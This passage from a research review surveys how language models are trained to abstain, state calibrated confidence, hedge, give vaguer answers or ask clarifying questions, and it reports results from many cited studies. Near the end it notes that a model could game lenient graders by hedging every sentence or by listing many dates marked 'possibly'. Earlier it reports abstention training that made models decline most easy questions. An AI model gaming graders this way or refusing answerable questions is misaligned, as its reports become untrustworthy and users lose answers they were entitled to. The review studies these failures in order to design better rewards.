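| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 |

Calibration improved greatly with little or no loss of accuracy, but it remained poor on unfamiliar kinds of question. If stated confidence is off by more than 20 percentage points on average, showing only answers with at least 80% confidence doesn't guarantee that close to 80% of them are right.

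The combined reward also made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the paragraph questions, the model trained with the combined reward gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards did no better than chance. In mathematics, the figure was 67% with the combined reward, but a separate classifier that judged the answers of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards reached 78%. A developer able to run a second model might therefore get better abstention by using a separate classifier.

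The models trained for confidence also wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with their answers. Damani and colleagues checked whether this alone explained the improvement, and found that the reward accounted for most of it. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards for the same analysis lowered its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. When the confidence-trained model skipped the analysis, its calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points.

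Che and colleagues trained models to report confidence on the same mixture that had made their models stop answering, with 2 points for a right answer. They then applied the 82% threshold to the reported confidence. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 50%. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage reached 98%, accuracy 94% and the Brier score 0.05.

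The smaller model still declined to answer about a fifth of the easy questions, but this is far better than declining nearly all of them. Che and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how they measured confidence, which was with a probe that read the model's internal activity. They didn't test whether the model could state the same confidence in words. Kumaran and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it could, because they found that stated confidence follows commitment more than correctness. However, Damani and colleagues trained models to write down their confidence and found it much better calibrated afterwards.

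### When to train abstention directly

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on hard mathematics problems. They trained one model to report its confidence, much as Damani and colleagues had, and treated its answer as an abstention when its confidence fell below the threshold for each penalty. Models trained directly to abstain scored higher at every penalty above zero, especially at large penalties.

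The conditions in that comparison favoured direct training. The model already solved about 89% of the problems, so answering everything would have gained points at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, and lost only a few at 10. Even at a penalty of 10, the model didn't collapse. It declined 34% of the problems and got fewer than 3% wrong. Rewarding abstention is much riskier with Che and colleagues' mixture, in which most questions were too hard.

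Direct training also produces a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model with the penalty written in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the smallest and largest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. If a model reports its confidence instead, a developer can adjust how often it abstains by changing the threshold, as with a probe.

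The program can also fail to hide wrong answers. Damani and colleagues found that when they sampled their model repeatedly on unfamiliar questions, it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. At most one of those answers could be right, but any of them might pass the threshold and reach the user.

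## Responses between a full answer and "I don't know"

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. It answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so each answer had the right year but the wrong day and month. A program that replaced these doubtful answers with "I don't know" would have withheld the correct year too.

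### Answers with less detail

People who doubt an exact figure often give a wider range, as Goldsmith and colleagues found in experiments. Yona, Aharoni and Geva get a similar result from a model by sampling several answers and having a language model state what they have in common. For Bils, that is "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the output is "I don't know".

Ordinary tests would mark "1958" wrong because it isn't the full date. The researchers therefore took about 12,000 questions and listed correct answers to each at several levels of detail. When Google's PaLM 2-M answered normally, half of its answers matched none of the listed ones. Telling it to say "I don't know" when unsure cut this to between 35% and 37%, as did combining several sampled answers into one. With the instruction, the model abstained on about 20% of questions, and about 5% of its answers were correct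 but less detailed. With combined answers, it abstained on only 7% of questions, and about 20% of its answers were correct but less detailed.

Some of these extra correct answers may be guesses. Yona, Aharoni and Geva note that a model could say someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia without having learned anything about the person. Other answers are too uninformative to be of much use, such as "a playwright", which the test accepts as an answer to who wrote *The Adding Machine*, which is a play.

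### Training a model to leave out doubtful detail

Combining samples requires generating many answers to every question. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead trained four models to choose the level of detail in a single reply. They asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of well-known people's births and deaths, and looked for the most precise answer that at least 16 replies supported. They then trained the model to give that answer, whether or not it was true, or to say "I don't know" if too few replies agreed.

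To score the results, they measured how far a correct date narrows down a period of 1,000 years. An answer that leaves a span of *w* years earns

ln(1000/*w*) / ln(365,000)

which is 1 point for a single day. Any wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores 0. These values imply a correctness threshold for each level.

| Answer | Points if right | Answering beats abstaining above |
|---|---|---|
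| Full date | 1.00 | 50% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A vaguer answer scores less when correct, so the model has to be more confident in it. If a model were 20% sure of Bils's exact birthday and 95% sure of the year, giving the full date would score −0.60 on average and giving only the year would score 0.46.

The next table gives each model's average score on dates, multiplied by 100. For comparison, Ellinger and Groh also cut all of an untrained model's dates to the same level of detail, which they chose afterwards because it scored best.

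| Model | Untrained | Samples combined | One level for all dates | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training improved every model's score, but for Gemma, cutting every date to the year worked about twice as well. When the smallest model's dates were all cut to the century, 87% of its answers were right, but it scored only 3.4 because the answers were too vague.

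Vague answers can also score too well. On other subjects, Ellinger and Groh ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, and preferred the more detailed of two correct answers. Stock replies such as "an author" won more comparisons than they lost against every model, trained or not, because they were rarely wrong. Gemma got more questions right after training but lost more comparisons to its untrained version than it won. In 916 of the 1,103 it lost, it had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

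In a longer text, a program can change one doubtful claim and leave the rest. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that replaces uncertain claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them. Across five models, the method struck a better balance between avoiding errors and keeping information than seven alternatives.

### Putting doubt into words

Someone who needs a full date can't use "1958", but might be able to check a full date given with a hedge. The hedge can be unclear, though. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

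Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for hedging on the grounds that abstention withholds too many right answers, which a hedging model could still give. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. If the 71% rose to 85%, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

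If a model hedged every answer, users couldn't tell which ones to check. Yona, Geva and Matias want hedges to match the model's own uncertainty about each answer. "I'm confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" would mean that it might give a different one. This is easier than identifying which answers are true, but a model that always wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital could do so confidently and still meet the standard.

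They also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that an assistant can flag doubt about one date or one line of code without hedging the whole response. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives a different reason to hedge. When the assistant expressed doubt in the first person, it helped people reach correct answers, though it also made them less keen to use the assistant.

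### A reward based on what readers conclude

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, a doctor who read such a model's medical notes could weigh treatments using realistic odds.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first stage, the researchers sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model summarise them, stating each claim with a confidence that reflected how often it appeared. They then trained Llama to write such summaries. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to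 the correct answer.

Suppose a patient has condition A with probability 60% and condition B otherwise. The average reward is about −1.85 if the text states A without hedging and the reader therefore puts 99% on A and 1% on B, but −0.67 if the text gives the true odds and the reader adopts them. The simulated reader gives no probability to answers that the text doesn't mention, so this reward also favours naming plausible candidates over a bare "I don't know".

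The new model led readers to much better calibrated predictions than a version trained only for factual accuracy, with similar or better accuracy. This held for human readers too, but the researchers had told them to ignore what they already knew, so people with their own opinions may respond differently.

The hedged text can still mislead. Asked for a biography of Rory Byrne, a South African designer of racing cars, the model was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. It was 90% confident that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism. Across 500 biographies, the share of correct claims rose even after the first training stage alone, which Band and colleagues attribute to the model making less precise claims.

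### How well hedges match a model's own uncertainty

A model might use "I think" differently from people but still consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more replies and counting how many contradicted it. By that measure, ChatGPT would have had high confidence in "Bils was born in 1958" and low confidence in any of its three dates.

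Within one set of questions, a model's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge fairly well. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.26 when the average was applied to a different set of questions. A user who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" in one subject could therefore misjudge its confidence in another.

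Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people also differ substantially in how much doubt they hear in the same phrase.

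Training can bring a model's wording closer to its internal confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched how much the models' sampled answers agreed with each other. When a reply's scores matched better than average, its reward could be up to doubled if the model had also correctly predicted how well it would do. Another model then turned the scores into hedges suited to the context.

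Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match between wording and confidence. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. On an earlier version of the scale, a score of 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, according to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). Llama was better than GPT-5 at expressing its doubts, but it got only 41% of questions right, compared with 69% for GPT-5.

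### Judging a clarifying question by what follows

The other replies all use only what the model already knows. A clarifying question can get it more information, but ordinary ratings of single replies miss this benefit because it comes a turn later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge the question only after the user has answered it.

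In one study, researchers used questions with several accepted answers and matched each answer to a simulated user who wanted it. Each simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered that user. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The researchers scored a direct answer the same way and chose it if the scores tied.

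For example, five people might ask who won last year's football final, three meaning soccer and two meaning American football. A correct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies all five if the model can correctly name both winners. If it can name only the soccer winner, asking also satisfies three, and the method breaks the tie in favor of the direct answer. The method therefore discourages a model from asking when the reply wouldn't help it satisfy more people.

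Zhang, Knox and Choi measured the overlap between the answers a model gave and those users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it answered directly and 31.5 after learning from demonstrations to ask a question every time. Further training with a standard reward model, based on single replies, lowered the score to 30.9. Further training based on the outcomes of later turns raised it to 36.5.

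These gains probably overstate what real users would see. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted and may have hinted at it, even though the researchers threw out replies that contained it. A real user who asks when Bils was born doesn't know the answer and so can't hint at it. Hints might explain why asking a clarifying question raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one accepted answer, though the researchers think clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general.

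The models were also poor at judging when to ask a clarifying question. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

### Rewards over whole conversations

Conversations often need more than one question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. The reward is

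task success − length penalty + interactivity

where the length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1 point, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

The best trained version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems that simulated users brought to it, up from 11% before training, and used about 30% less text. Prompting the original model to ask questions raised the figure to 12.5%, but the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The interactivity rating used in the reward can favour a question that seems engaging but adds nothing.

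Needless questions can make a model perform worse than one that never asks. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied ambiguous references in dialogue. One method that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for always answering directly. Each question reduced the reward, so this method's average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for answering directly. Another method asked in every ambiguous case and no others, and its average reward was 0.938. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) likewise found that models with similar success rates could differ widely in reward because some asked too much or stopped at the wrong time.

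Simulated users may be more patient than real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training an assistant under varying limits on interaction, then testing it with people to measure both the quality of the result and the burden on them.

### Four replies to one question

An assistant that knows the year of Bils's birth but not the day could reply in any of these ways.

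| Reply | What the user learns |
|---|---|
| "I think it was 22 March 1958." | A wrong date to check, with no sign that the year is reliable |
| "In 1958, but I don't know the day." | The right year, and exactly what is missing |
| "Do you need the full date, or just the year?" | Nothing yet, though the assistant can help if the year is enough |
| "I don't know." | That the assistant can't give the date, but not that it knows the year |

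The second reply is the best. It makes the clarifying question unnecessary, because a user who needs only the year already has it, and one who needs the day knows to look elsewhere. A question would be more useful if the user might mean a different Mark Bils. The hedged date would be reasonable if the assistant were fairly sure of the day, but ChatGPT's three answers suggest it was not.

### Grading partial answers

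Designers of tests that accept hedged answers have to decide how much credit to give them. The grading instructions in *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, not an abstention. This is a sensible way to count abstentions, but a test that then checked only whether "left" was correct would give a lucky guess full credit.

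Graders can also be too lenient with hedged errors. Yona, Geva and Matias define a hallucination as a confident error, so a model could avoid all hallucinations by hedging every sentence. They warn that a model might learn to sound unsure when it sees simple cues, such as a rare name in the question, without drawing on its own uncertainty.

A grader that searches a reply for the correct answer is even easier to exploit, because a model can list a dozen dates with "possibly" before each. Band and colleagues remove the incentive to do this by scoring the reader's prediction instead. A reader who thinks the twelve dates are equally likely can give each only about an 8% chance, so the reward would be about −2.5 even if the list included the right date. A correct date stated with confidence would earn nearly 0.
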